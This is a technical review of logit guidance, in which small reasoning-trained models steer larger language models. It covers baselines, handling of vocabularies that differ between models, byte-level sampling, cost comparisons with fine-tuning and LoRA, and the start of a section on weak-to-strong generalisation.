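With VL-Rethinker-7B as guider, the 32B target gains an average of 2.4 points over the five tests in the conference version, the same as from direct training. At 72B, guidance adds 2.7 points and direct training adds 5.9. Guidance therefore matches training at 32B largely because training adds so little at that size. At 72B, the recovery rate ranges from 24% on MathVision to 60% on MathVista.

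The 72B target also loses 1.9 points on MathVision with OpenVLThinker-7B, the guider that gave the 32B target its largest gain on that test. The 2025 version reports two more losses at 72B, of 1.6 and 1.8 points on R1-Onevision-Bench. These almost disappear in the conference results because the score of the target alone is lower, at 50.4% instead of 52.0%, while the guided scores are the same.

Other baselines are just as uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured the unguided 32B and 72B models at 48.5% and 57.2% on MathVerse, against 53.8% and 55.1% in *ProxyThinker*. With Wang and colleagues' figures, guidance would look much better at 32B, while at 72B one guider would add 1.4 points, another would add nothing, and the third would lower the score. The 38.4% on MathVision appears to be a published figure that Xiao and colleagues did not measure again. They also used each guider's own prompt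 template but did not report the target's unguided score with those templates. Wang and colleagues' training prompt includes a hint to reflect regularly, which might change the target's answers even without guidance.

### Does guidance help with knowledge?

On MMMU, the 32B target answers about four fewer of the 900 questions correctly with any of the three guiders than without guidance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does little for questions that depend on knowledge, and that guidance therefore has the same limitation. In their example, a photograph shows people in white sitting in a circle, and the question asks which controversial groups they might be mistaken for. Without guidance, the target chooses Scientology and the Hare Krishna. The guider rejects that option and chooses the Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate, and with guidance the target switches to that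 answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it depend on which baseline is used. Wang and colleagues scored the unguided 32B model at 59.4% on MMMU and their trained version at 65.6%, a gain of 6.2 points. Xiao and colleagues compare the same 65.6% with their own baseline of 67.5%, so training appears to lower the score by 1.9 points.

On MMMU-Pro, guidance appears to add a modest 2.2 to 3.3 points at 32B, but the baseline and guided scores come from different teams. Wang and colleagues measured the baseline, while Xiao and colleagues measured the guided scores and say they followed the same protocol. Guidance shows no benefit where one team measured both scores.

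### Why a weak guider can still help

OpenVLThinker-7B solves 25.3% of the MathVision problems, barely more than the small base model's 25.1%. Its guidance still raised the 32B target model's score from 38.4% to 40.8%, or by about 73 problems. The changes from training can therefore help a large model even when they hardly improve the small one.

Rechecking answers, for example, can help a larger model even when it doesn't help a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gets 25 of 100 answers right. If it rechecks them all, corrects three wrong answers and spoils three right ones, it still has 25. A larger model starts with 38, corrects six because its second attempts are better, spoils three and ends with 41.

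Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about the area of a room. They gave the models the same faulty solution to continue. The target and the small base both went straight to a final answer, while the guider favored "Wait", "However" and "But". On its own, the guider only repeated the answer options and chose the wrong one. With guidance, the target wrote "Wait", divided the room into rectangles and found the right expression.

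When Wang and colleagues forced a model without the special training to rethink every answer, it sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Its MathVision score improved by 2.5% in relative terms, compared with 8.5% for the model that had learned to choose when to rethink.

OpenVLThinker-7B is an unlikely source of a rechecking habit, though. Deng and colleagues found that long, repetitive reflections harmed their model, so for the first round of imitation they cut the solutions off at phrases such as "But wait". Some reflection survived, but the guider's effect on MathVision may come more from other changes in how it works through a problem. The same habit also doesn't help the 72B target, which starts from almost the same score as the 32B target. Stronger guiders generally produced larger gains in these experiments, but the MathVision result at 32B is an exception.

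### Changing the guidance strength

Xiao and colleagues tried every α from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, with the 32B target and two of the guiders. They report gains on MathVerse and MathVision for values up to about 1. With VL-Rethinker-7B, the best values gave 57.2% on MathVerse and 40.3% on MathVision, close to the trained 32B model's 56.9% and 40.5%. These scores come from picking the best of 15 values on the test problems, so some of the improvement over α = 0.5 is probably luck.

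The conference slides also include a comparison labelled contrastive decoding, which apparently adds the guider's logits without subtracting those of the small base model. It reaches only about 55% on MathVerse and 39% on MathVision, which supports subtracting them.

As α rises towards 1.5, accuracy falls towards the guider's own. At a very large α, the program picks the token whose logit training raised the most, which is often not the guider's first choice. Suppose the guider gives "So" a logit of 5 and "Wait" a logit of 1, so that it would pick "So" on its own. If the small base gives them 5 and −2, the differences are 0 for "So" and 3 for "Wait", and a large enough α makes the target pick "Wait". The falling accuracy is therefore better described as too much steering than as the guider increasingly dominating the decoding, which is Xiao and colleagues' explanation. They plot the guider's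 score as the value at infinite α, but accuracy could drop below that score beyond 1.5.

### More attempts favor the unguided target

To measure pass@k, Xiao and colleagues used 114 MathVision problems without answer options and sampled at temperature 0.6. VL-Rethinker-7B scored higher than the small base model with up to four attempts and lower with more. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern in text models.

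With one attempt, the guided 32B target scored higher than both the target alone and the trained 32B model. From two attempts on, it scored between the other two, and the unguided target came out ahead as the number of attempts grew. Guidance seems to have made the target more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it also reduced variety somewhat, though less than direct training did. By contrast, RAST's guided target sometimes beat its untrained target even with many attempts. The test had only 114 problems, so small gaps in score mean little, but these results give no reason to add a guider for someone who can check many answers.

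## Guiding a model that has a different vocabulary

In nearly all the experiments so far, the target, the guider and the small base come from one family of models with a shared vocabulary. The formula needs this because it adds logits position by position. If position 5,000 stands for "Wait" in the small models and "blue" in the target, guidance raises the logit for "blue" wherever training raised the logit for "Wait". The two lists of logits may also differ in length.

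Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in where they cut the text as well as in how they number the tokens, so renumbering is not enough to match two vocabularies. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Incorrect", which can be one token or three. According to *SharedSAE* (2026), Qwen3 and Google's Gemma models give each digit its own token, while other models group digits.

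| Text | One tokenizer | Another tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Inc + orr + ect |
| 1989 | 198 + 9 | 1 + 9 + 8 + 9 |

When the target model's vocabulary differs from that of the small models, some of its tokens have no counterpart in theirs. The target's output can also end partway through what the small models treat as a single token, and the small models then have to continue from there.

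### Matching tokens by spelling

Zhang and colleagues match the vocabularies with a table they build once, before generating any text. The table pairs tokens by minimum edit distance, the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one token into the other. During guidance, each target token receives the logit difference of the small models' token it is paired with. Looking up the pairs adds almost no running time.

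Tokens that exist in both vocabularies have a distance of zero, so the table pairs them correctly. These tokens probably include most of the words that matter for long reasoning, such as "Wait" and "But". *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.643 between the Qwen and Llama tokenizers, on a scale where 1 means identical.

The table works less well for tokens without an exact counterpart. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-model Control*, point out that this kind of matching can pair "ultimate" with "estimate". Both "estimate" and "ultimately" are two edits away from "ultimate", so edit distance alone cannot identify the better match. Numbers have the same problem. If the small models' vocabulary has only single digits, the target's token "198" is two deletions away from "1", "9" and "8". Only "1" makes sense, because the small models would write it first. Even then, "198",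 "144" and "100" all receive the same adjustment, so the guider cannot help the target choose between them.

For each token in the target's vocabulary, Wu and colleagues find tokens that begin with it or are prefixes of it, then pick the closest by edit distance. For "ultimate", the candidates include "ultimately", "ult" and "u", and the rule picks "ultimately". A simple alternative is to pair only identical tokens and leave the rest unadjusted.

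They tested this rule with a model of only 110 million weights. They trained it to adjust the logits of Llama-2-7B so that Llama followed instructions, then added the same model's output to the logits of Mistral-7B, which has a different vocabulary. GPT-4 compared Mistral-7B's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral-7B won 6.8% of the comparisons on its own, 30.2% with adjustments matched only by edit distance, and 33.3% with the prefix rule. A crude table can therefore transfer most of the benefit, at least for following instructions. Neither rule helps with text in a language that the small model's vocabulary does not cover.

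Wu and colleagues also provide some evidence that an adjustment from one model family can suit another. They fine-tuned several models and measured the distance between the resulting changes in their token scores. The training data affected this distance more than the model family did. The distance was 0.66 between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which were trained on the same instructions. It was 1.05 between Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, but rose to 4.76 when Llama-2-7B was trained on school mathematics problems instead.

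### When the small models must continue from mid-word

A table of tokens does not help when two models split the same word differently. Yun and colleagues describe a case in which two models jointly write the name "Sofia". They first choose the token "So", but one of the models was trained with "Sofia" as a single token. When it has to continue the name from "So", it predicts a stray "Ã". The error becomes part of the text, and the models may repeat it.

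Such errors can substantially lower accuracy in long answers. Yun and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-7B with InternLM3-8B by averaging their next-token probabilities. On MATH-500, with written reasoning, the two models scored 72.4% and 74.8% alone, but averaging at every token scored only 59.6%. Their own method, which scored 77.6%, skips averaging where the preceding token ends partway through one of the other model's tokens, or where the models already agree sufficiently. It also sharpens the average when it is too spread out. Averaging at every token did not cause a similar drop when the models answered multiple-choice questions directly, without written reasoning.

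Awkward token breaks may affect logit guidance less than averaging. The guider and the small base share a tokenizer, so a bad break affects both, and subtracting their logits cancels any error they share. Numbers also cause less trouble when the small models read one digit at a time, because any number the target writes can be split into single digits. The risk is greater when the target writes single digits and the small models use three-digit tokens, because the small models will then often have to continue from an unfamiliar split.

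### ThinkLogit on Llama, OLMo and EXAONE

Zhang and colleagues used this table to let R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B guide three models from other families: Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B from the research institute Ai2, and LG's EXAONE-3.5-32B. Unlike ThinkLogit's main target, all three had already been trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose for all three, and EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 points.

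These results come from one benchmark, with one greedy answer per problem. Greedy decoding tends to make reasoning models repeat text, so the scores may understate what guidance can do. There are also no repeated samples to show how stable the scores are.

The size of the gain also suggests that the test may not have included all 500 problems. With one answer to each of 500 problems, scores can change only in steps of 0.2 points, so a gain of 25.9 points is not possible. It would fit the 262 problems at levels 4 and 5 that Zhang and colleagues used in their first preprint, where 68 more correct answers would add 25.95 points. On those problems, the guider alone scored 47.7% with one sampled answer each. If the cross-family test used the same set, the guided targets need to beat roughly this score, although greedy decoding could change it.

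Zhang and colleagues give a more complete comparison in their second preprint, with eight sampled answers to each AMC problem.

| | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guider alone, 1.5B | 51.6 | 5,100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B alone | 53.8 | 2,400 |
| Llama with ThinkLogit | 55.8 | 3,200 |
| Llama with ThinkLogit-DPO | 59.3 | 3,400 |

Plain guidance adds two points to Llama's score, or about six correct answers out of 320, which could easily be chance. The 5.5-point gain with the retrained guider is more convincing. That guider was trained on answers from Qwen2.5-32B, not Llama, so its extra training seems to carry over to another model family. However, Zhang and colleagues again give no score for that guider alone.

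Guidance makes Llama's answers about a third longer, but it made Qwen2.5-32B's answers five times as long on the same test. Zhang and colleagues found self-corrections in Llama's answers, such as "Wait, no", but the smaller change in length suggests that less of the guider's behavior transfers. The different vocabulary may not be the cause, because Llama is also larger than the Qwen target and already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek's distilled models include an 8B version of Llama that shares the target's vocabulary. Using it as the guider, once with the shared vocabulary and once with a deliberately imperfect matching table, would show how much imperfect matching weakens the guidance.

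### Guiding one byte at a time

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, work with bytes instead of matching tokens. Computers store text as bytes, each with 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If each model's token probabilities can be converted into probabilities for the next byte, the three lists cover the same 256 values, whatever the models' vocabularies.

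Converting a model's next-token predictions into next-byte predictions requires considering tokens that began before the end of the text. Just taking the first byte of the predicted next token fails when the text ends in the middle of a word. For example, given "Hello wor", the small model OLMo2-1B assigns the continuation "ld" a probability of only 0.05%, because its training text always had " world" as a single token. Given just "Hello", it assigns " world" 3%. Hayase and colleagues' program, ByteSampler, does the conversion in four steps.

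1. It finds the token sequences that cover the text so far, where only the last token may run past the end.
2. It discards sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. For the common type of tokenizer that the method supports, checking each pair of neighbouring tokens is enough.
3. It works out the model's probability for each remaining sequence.
4. It groups the sequences by the next byte, adds up each group and divides by the overall total.

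Suppose the text so far ends in "hypot" and the possible sequences are "hypothesis" at 3%, "hypothetical" at 1%, and "hyp" followed by "otenuse" at 4% (these numbers are invented). The first two continue with "h" and the third with "e", so each letter has a probability of 4/8, or 50%.

For guidance, the program does this for all three models and uses the logarithms of the byte probabilities as logits in the usual formula. If the small base model gives "e" a probability of 50% and the guider gives it 80%, guidance at α = 1 raises the target's probability from 50% to 80%. The program then samples a byte, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

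The conversion hardly changes a single model's predictions. For OLMo2-1B, encoding English text took 0.85 bits per character before conversion and 0.87 after (lower is better). But even when all three models are converted accurately, guiding byte by byte can still give a different result from guiding token by token. In the following invented example, all three models share a vocabulary, so both methods are possible.

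| | "Wait" | "We" | "So" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 2% | 38% | 60% |
| Guider | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Target | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Guided by token | 17.5% | 3.7% | 78.8% |
| Guided by byte | 8.3% | 1.7% | 90.0% |

Training made the small model write "Wait" far more often, but mostly in place of "We". The probability of starting with "W" stayed at 40%, so byte-level guidance does not change the target's first letter and favors "Wait" only after the target has written "W". The same loss occurs when guidance rescales single tokens instead of whole answers, and guiding in smaller steps can make it worse. Nobody has measured how often this matters in practice.

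### What byte-level guidance achieved

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, with OLMo2-1B-Instruct as the guider and OLMo2-1B as the small base. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for answer length. The table gives scores in percent.

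| Test | Target alone | Guider alone | Guided target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |

On GSM8K, the guided target scores 21 points more than the better of the two models, with a margin of error of about two points. On MMLU, the target alone scores little better than guessing, but the guided target beats the guider by 24 points, so much of the knowledge must come from the target. On AlpacaEval 2, the guided target does no better than the 1B guider alone, although Hayase and colleagues write that the guided model consistently outperforms the guider.

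These results show that a model from one family can guide a model from another, and that the combination can perform much better than either model alone. They do not show that guidance can transfer a long chain of thought, because the guider here is an ordinary instruction-trained model.

The method is also slow for long answers, because each byte needs its own step. English text averages about 4.5 characters per token, so the 6,071 tokens of an average ThinkLogit answer would take about 27,000 steps. Earlier conversions were slower. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that one took several hours on 40 test examples that normally take a few minutes. ByteSampler generates the same number of bytes in a little over a third of the time that method needs.

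### Other routes and a missing comparison

Developers could give the small models the target's tokenizer instead of translating the logits. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) does this without further training. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the method builds the list for a new token by combining the lists of a few tokens the model already has. *TokAlign++* (2026) also replaces a model's vocabulary, and works better the more the old and new vocabularies overlap. For logit guidance, both small models would need the new tokenizer, and if the replacement damaged only one of them, the damage would show up in the logit difference.

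*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) mentions the alternative of converting one model's probabilities into probabilities over another model's tokens. This could keep the speed of working with tokens without relying on similar spellings.

The most recent cross-family result comes from *Logit Grafting*, listed for ICML 2026. It uses a "vocabulary bridge" to apply the logit difference of a 1.5B Qwen pair to Llama-3-8B, which raises the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K by 15%. Within the Qwen family, a 1.5B pair recovers 84% to 92% of the gap between a 7B base model and its trained version on mathematics tests. Because the two results use different measures, comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement is lost by using the bridge.

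No one appears to have compared edit-distance matching with byte-level guidance on the same three models. Hayase and colleagues suspect that methods which match vocabularies distort the sampling, but they did not test ThinkLogit's table. Their gains are much larger than ThinkLogit's on Llama, but they guided an untrained 8B model on easier problems, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is better. Running both methods on Llama-3.3-70B with the same Qwen pair and the AMC problems would be a fair test. With only 40 problems, the extra computation for working in bytes should be manageable.

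## Fine-tuning the large model instead: accuracy, cost and access

Anyone with a large model's weights can directly train it to reason. Zhang and colleagues say the cost is often prohibitive and present guidance as the practical alternative. For a 32B model, the cost is often prohibitive for long reinforcement learning runs but not for training by imitation.

### Accuracy compared with fine-tuned 32B models

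Zhang and colleagues compare ThinkLogit with two fine-tuned models the same size as the target. The first, s1.1-32B, is a later version of Muennighoff and colleagues' model and was trained on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The second, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is from the same family as the guider and was trained on about 800,000 examples. The table gives avg@8 in percent, with at most 8,192 tokens per answer.

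| Test | Target alone | ThinkLogit | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| MATH level 5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 |
| Average | 35.0 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 |

Both fine-tuned models beat the guided target on every test. Without guidance, the target averages 16.7 points below s1.1-32B and 25.2 points below R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Guidance adds 7.5 points, which closes 45% of the first gap and 30% of the second. If the baseline is instead the better of the unguided target and the guider on each test, guidance closes 35% and 22% of the gaps, respectively.

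The 30% figure is a fairer comparison than the 45% figure, because DeepSeek started from ThinkLogit's target model, while s1.1-32B started from Alibaba's instruction-trained model. Alibaba's model already scored far above the target on GPQA Diamond, so most of s1.1-32B's lead on that test probably has nothing to do with long reasoning.

The token limit may also make guidance look closer to fine-tuning than it is. Muennighoff and colleagues let s1.1-32B write much longer answers and report 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 32.9% and 25.4% in the table. The guided target would probably also score higher with a higher limit, but nobody has measured by how much. If its AIME 2024 score stayed at 22.5%, guidance would close 19% of the gap on that test instead of 43%.

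DeepSeek published the 32B model alongside the 1.5B guider, so anyone who can download the guider can also download a model that scores almost 18 points higher than the guided target. ThinkLogit's main experiment is a good test of the method, but in practice guidance is only worth considering for a target that nobody has trained to reason.

### What imitation costs

Muennighoff and colleagues trained their first model, s1-32B, in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and used the same procedure for s1.1-32B. That is about 7 GPU-hours, or roughly $21 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Training on all 59,000 of their examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave similar scores, with 53.3% against 50.0% on AIME 2024 and 58.1% against 57.6% on GPQA Diamond.

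Choosing the examples took more work than the training. Muennighoff and colleagues collected traces for all 59,000 questions before picking 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples scored only 36.7% on AIME 2024. Replacing the original traces, which came from a Google model, with DeepSeek-R1's traces for the same questions raised the AIME 2025 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team published its data, so others can skip this work.

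Retraining the guider for ThinkLogit-DPO may not take less compute than fine-tuning the large model. It took 16 GPU-hours if all four cards in Zhang and colleagues' training settings ran for the full four hours, though those cards are slower than the H100. Building the training pairs also required generating about 58,000 answers, half of them with the 32B target. ThinkLogit-DPO averages 43.5%, compared with 51.7% for s1.1-32B.

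Memory is a more serious obstacle than time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning of the target needs eight 80 GB GPUs, while the guided target runs on two 46 GB GPUs. Full fine-tuning stores extra numbers for every weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself. It usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

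### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this memory cost. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many. The trained matrices form an adapter, and training one takes only slightly more memory than running the model.

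LoRA also saves about a third of the computation. For an N × N matrix W, full fine-tuning needs roughly N² multiplications each to compute the output, to pass the error back to earlier layers, and to work out how W should change. LoRA replaces the last step with a much smaller calculation for A and B.

A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the unchanged weights in 4 bits each. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to fine-tune 65B models on a single GPU. Zhang and colleagues cite the QLoRA paper when they mention models too large to fine-tune on a practical budget, yet 65B is about twice the size of their 32B target. At 4 bits per weight, the target takes up about 16 GB, so the two GPUs that run ThinkLogit could probably train an adapter on it, although long traces would need a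 lot of extra memory.

Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning from small and medium-sized reasoning datasets, as measured by how well the models predicted text, not by benchmark scores. Adapters fell behind when the data exceeded their capacity. The lab's article estimates that training text contains about 1 bit of information per token and that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. Roughly, then, 1,000 traces of 9,000 tokens each contain 9 million bits and would fit in an adapter of about 5 million weights. At the same length, 800,000 traces would need 3.6 billion weights, more than a tenth as many as the target model has. This overstates the need, since a model can learn to reason without memorising every trace, but it suggests that adapters suit training like that of s1.1-32B better than that of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

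Later results support the same conclusion. In *SRPO* (2026), which trains a model using its own reflections on failed attempts, an adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME 2024 with about a third of the memory. The paper also cites an earlier finding that adapters lag behind full fine-tuning by 13% after large-scale imitation. Models with equal scores can still differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways.

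Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to retrain the guider for ThinkLogit-DPO, but only on its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters restricted to these layers learn clearly less well, even with the same number of trained weights. The restriction may therefore have limited the retrained guider's performance, although the lab did not test DPO. A more useful experiment would be to train an adapter on the target with the 1,000 public traces and compare it with ThinkLogit on the same hardware.

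### What reinforcement learning costs

Reinforcement learning takes much more compute because the model has to generate its own training data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question), whereas Muennighoff and colleagues needed 1,000. According to Zhang and colleagues, training even a 1.5B model this way can take thousands of GPU-hours.

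Short runs can be cheap, though. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a project that spent about $9 to substantially improve a 1.5B model's reasoning, using reinforcement learning and an adapter. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) ran this kind of training within 48 GB of GPU memory, which was too little for full fine-tuning.

Adapters suit reinforcement learning because this training gives the model little information to store. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries about one bit, however long the answer is. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, so it received at most about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has 3 million weights on an 8B model, and it matched full fine-tuning. The company's reinforcement learning experiments used 8B models, so they don't show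 whether the same holds at 32B. An adapter also doesn't reduce the number of answers the model has to write during training, and writing them is a major part of the cost for a large model.

RAST is aimed at this expensive case. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that training the guider and running the guided model takes up to 50% less GPU memory than reinforcement learning on the target. For a 14B target with a 7B guider, their estimate is about 100 GB on two 80 GB cards. They calculated these figures rather than measuring them, assuming that training keeps three copies of the model in memory at 2 bytes per weight. A 14B model spread over four GPUs would then take up 14/4 × 2 × 3 = 21 GB on each, before working memory.

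One of the three copies is a critic, a model that predicts rewards, but *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* explains that GRPO, the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues name, does not use one. Without the critic, the 21 GB drops to 14 GB. The same correction applies to the guider, so the relative saving hardly changes; it comes mainly from the guider being about half the target's size or less. A 1.5B guider would save far more memory, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the trained 32B model. The estimate also leaves out adapters, which would reduce the memory needed to train either model.

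### Running costs

Guidance takes less compute for training but more for every answer. On two Nvidia L40S cards, Zhang and colleagues measured 10.1 tokens per second for the target, 7.6 for the guided target and 9.1 for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model is exactly the target's size, so it is probably slower because its answers are longer, and each token takes slightly more work as the text grows. It is therefore fairer to compare guidance with the fine-tuned model, and it is about 16% slower than that model, compared with 25% slower than the original target.

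The length of the answers affects the total time more than the generation speed does. The target's usual answer of 1,167 tokens takes about 116 seconds, while a guided answer of 6,071 tokens takes about 799 seconds. A fine-tuned model that reasons at length also needs most of this extra time.

Zhang and colleagues ran the three models one after another in a prototype. Xiao and colleagues used better software to speed up a similar prototype, which took 19,133 seconds to answer 304 visual mathematics problems on eight A100 GPUs with a 32B target and a 7B guider. Moving to vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, cut this to 578 seconds. They then split the large model across the GPUs, ran the small models alongside it in separate groups and combined the logits just before choosing each token, which cut the time to 501 seconds. The trained 32B model, also run with vLLM, took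 451 seconds and solved one more problem.

An 11% delay is small for a method that adds 14 billion weights to a 32B model. Some of the small models' work runs while the GPUs would otherwise be idle, and a busy server has less idle time. The extra weights take up memory however busy the server is. The 1.5B pair raises the total only from 32 to 35 billion weights, but the 14B pair, which includes RAST's best guider, raises it to 60 billion. At 2 bytes per weight, that takes about 120 GB, compared with 64 GB for the 32B model alone.

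### How many answers repay the training?

Using Zhang and colleagues' speeds, a 6,000-token answer takes 789 seconds with guidance and 659 seconds from a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning saves 130 seconds on two GPUs, or 260 GPU-seconds per answer. The number of answers that repays the training is:

training time in GPU-seconds / GPU-seconds saved per answer

For Muennighoff and colleagues' training, this is (16 × 26 × 60)/260, or 96 answers. The calculation assumes that both models write equally long answers one at a time, that all GPUs cost the same per hour, and that the guider and the training examples are free. The last column below instead assumes that an H100 costs three times as much per hour as an L40S. The cost of reinforcement learning is invented for illustration.

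| Training | GPU-hours | Answers to break even | With H100s at three times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1,000 examples | 7 | 96 | 288 |
| Imitation, 59,000 examples | 394 | 5,450 | 16,350 |
| Reinforcement learning (assumed) | 10,000 | 138,000 | 415,000 |

To evaluate ThinkLogit, Zhang and colleagues generated 5,056 answers, eight for each of 632 questions. On these assumptions, the extra running time would have been enough to complete the smallest training run more than 50 times.

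Efficient software changes the break-even point considerably. In Xiao and colleagues' test, the trained model saved 50 seconds on eight GPUs over 304 answers, or about 1.3 GPU-seconds per answer. At that rate, the model would need to generate about 19,000 answers to save 7 GPU-hours, although the answers in the test were probably much shorter than 6,000 tokens.

These figures do not include the difference in accuracy. At the average scores in the first table, the guided target takes about 1,860 seconds per correct answer and s1.1-32B takes about 1,270. Guidance makes more sense for someone who wants to try a new target on a few dozen questions or would otherwise need a long reinforcement learning run.

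### Guiding a model without its weights

A user who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't fine-tune it. Guidance doesn't require the weights, but it requires either the large model's logits at every step or a way to change them.

Zhang and colleagues cite logit_bias, a setting in OpenAI's interface that lets users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens, as evidence that this is feasible. But the setting applies one list of adjustments to a whole request, so it cannot replace a guider, whose adjustments change with every token.

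The setting could work if the user requested one token at a time. For each token, the user would run the two small models locally, send α times their logit difference as the list of adjustments, and add the returned token to the text. The user would not need to see the target's logits. But a 6,000-token answer would take 6,000 requests, and because each request contains all the text so far, the provider would receive about 18 million input tokens in total. The interface would also have to accept adjustments for enough tokens and continue an unfinished answer exactly where it stopped, and the user would need to know how the target divides text into tokens.

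If an interface instead returns the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, the user can add the difference to those and choose among them. This could be enough for guiders trained by reinforcement learning, because *Sparse but Critical* found that the token such training favors is usually among the untrained model's top three. The user would still have to send one request per token.

Providers can change or withdraw these settings, so anyone planning to use guidance this way has to check the current documentation for the model. The experiments provide little evidence that guiding reasoning this way works. ThinkLogit, RAST and ProxyThinker all guided models with published weights. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, but only on multiple-choice questions, where a single token determines the answer.

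Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a guider on a user's own device could steer a central model without exposing private data. This protects the data used to train the guider but not the question or the answer, because the central model has to process both at every step.

### Switching guidance off and reusing a guider

Setting α to 0 restores the original target model. Full fine-tuning overwrites the weights, though a developer can keep a copy of the old ones. Adapters leave the original weights unchanged, so they are as easy to remove as guidance. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one server can hold many adapters and apply different ones to different requests.

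Reuse is a clearer advantage of guidance. An adapter fits only the model it was trained on, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one 1.5B guider for Qwen, Llama, OLMo and EXAONE targets. This could save a lot of compute if each target would otherwise need its own long reinforcement learning run. There is less to save if the alternative is imitation, which takes only about 7 GPU-hours for a 32B model, and its 1,000 traces are also reusable because any model can learn from ordinary text. Guidance may also be weaker outside the guider's own family, since it raised Llama's AMC score by only two points.

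Ouyang and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by training an adapter on the target to imitate the adjustments that guidance makes. The small models would then be needed only during training, and the finished model would run at almost the target's normal speed.

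## Weak-to-strong generalisation: training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A large model can learn from a small model's answers instead of using its logits. In the OpenAI study *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models label training examples, then fine-tuned larger models on those labels, including the incorrect ones. The larger models nearly always became more accurate than the small ones, a result the team named weak-to-strong generalisation. Some papers on logit guidance now use the same name, although their method and research question are different.

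### Small models as stand-ins for people

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, which works as long as people can tell. If a model more capable than any person wrote a million lines of complicated code, reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code did what they had asked or was safe to run, so developers would have to train the model on judgements that were often wrong. Burns and colleagues had no such model to test, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the more capable model.

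1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels. The student never saw the correct ones.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy, the strong ceiling, represents what the large model can do with good supervision.

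The performance gap recovered compares the three accuracies:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60%. A student that copied every label would recover nothing. The recovery rate used for guidance has the same form, but it is measured from the untrained large model's score instead of the weak model's.

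### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

The models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. In the 22 language tasks, each question had two possible answers, and the subjects included ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred.

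| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
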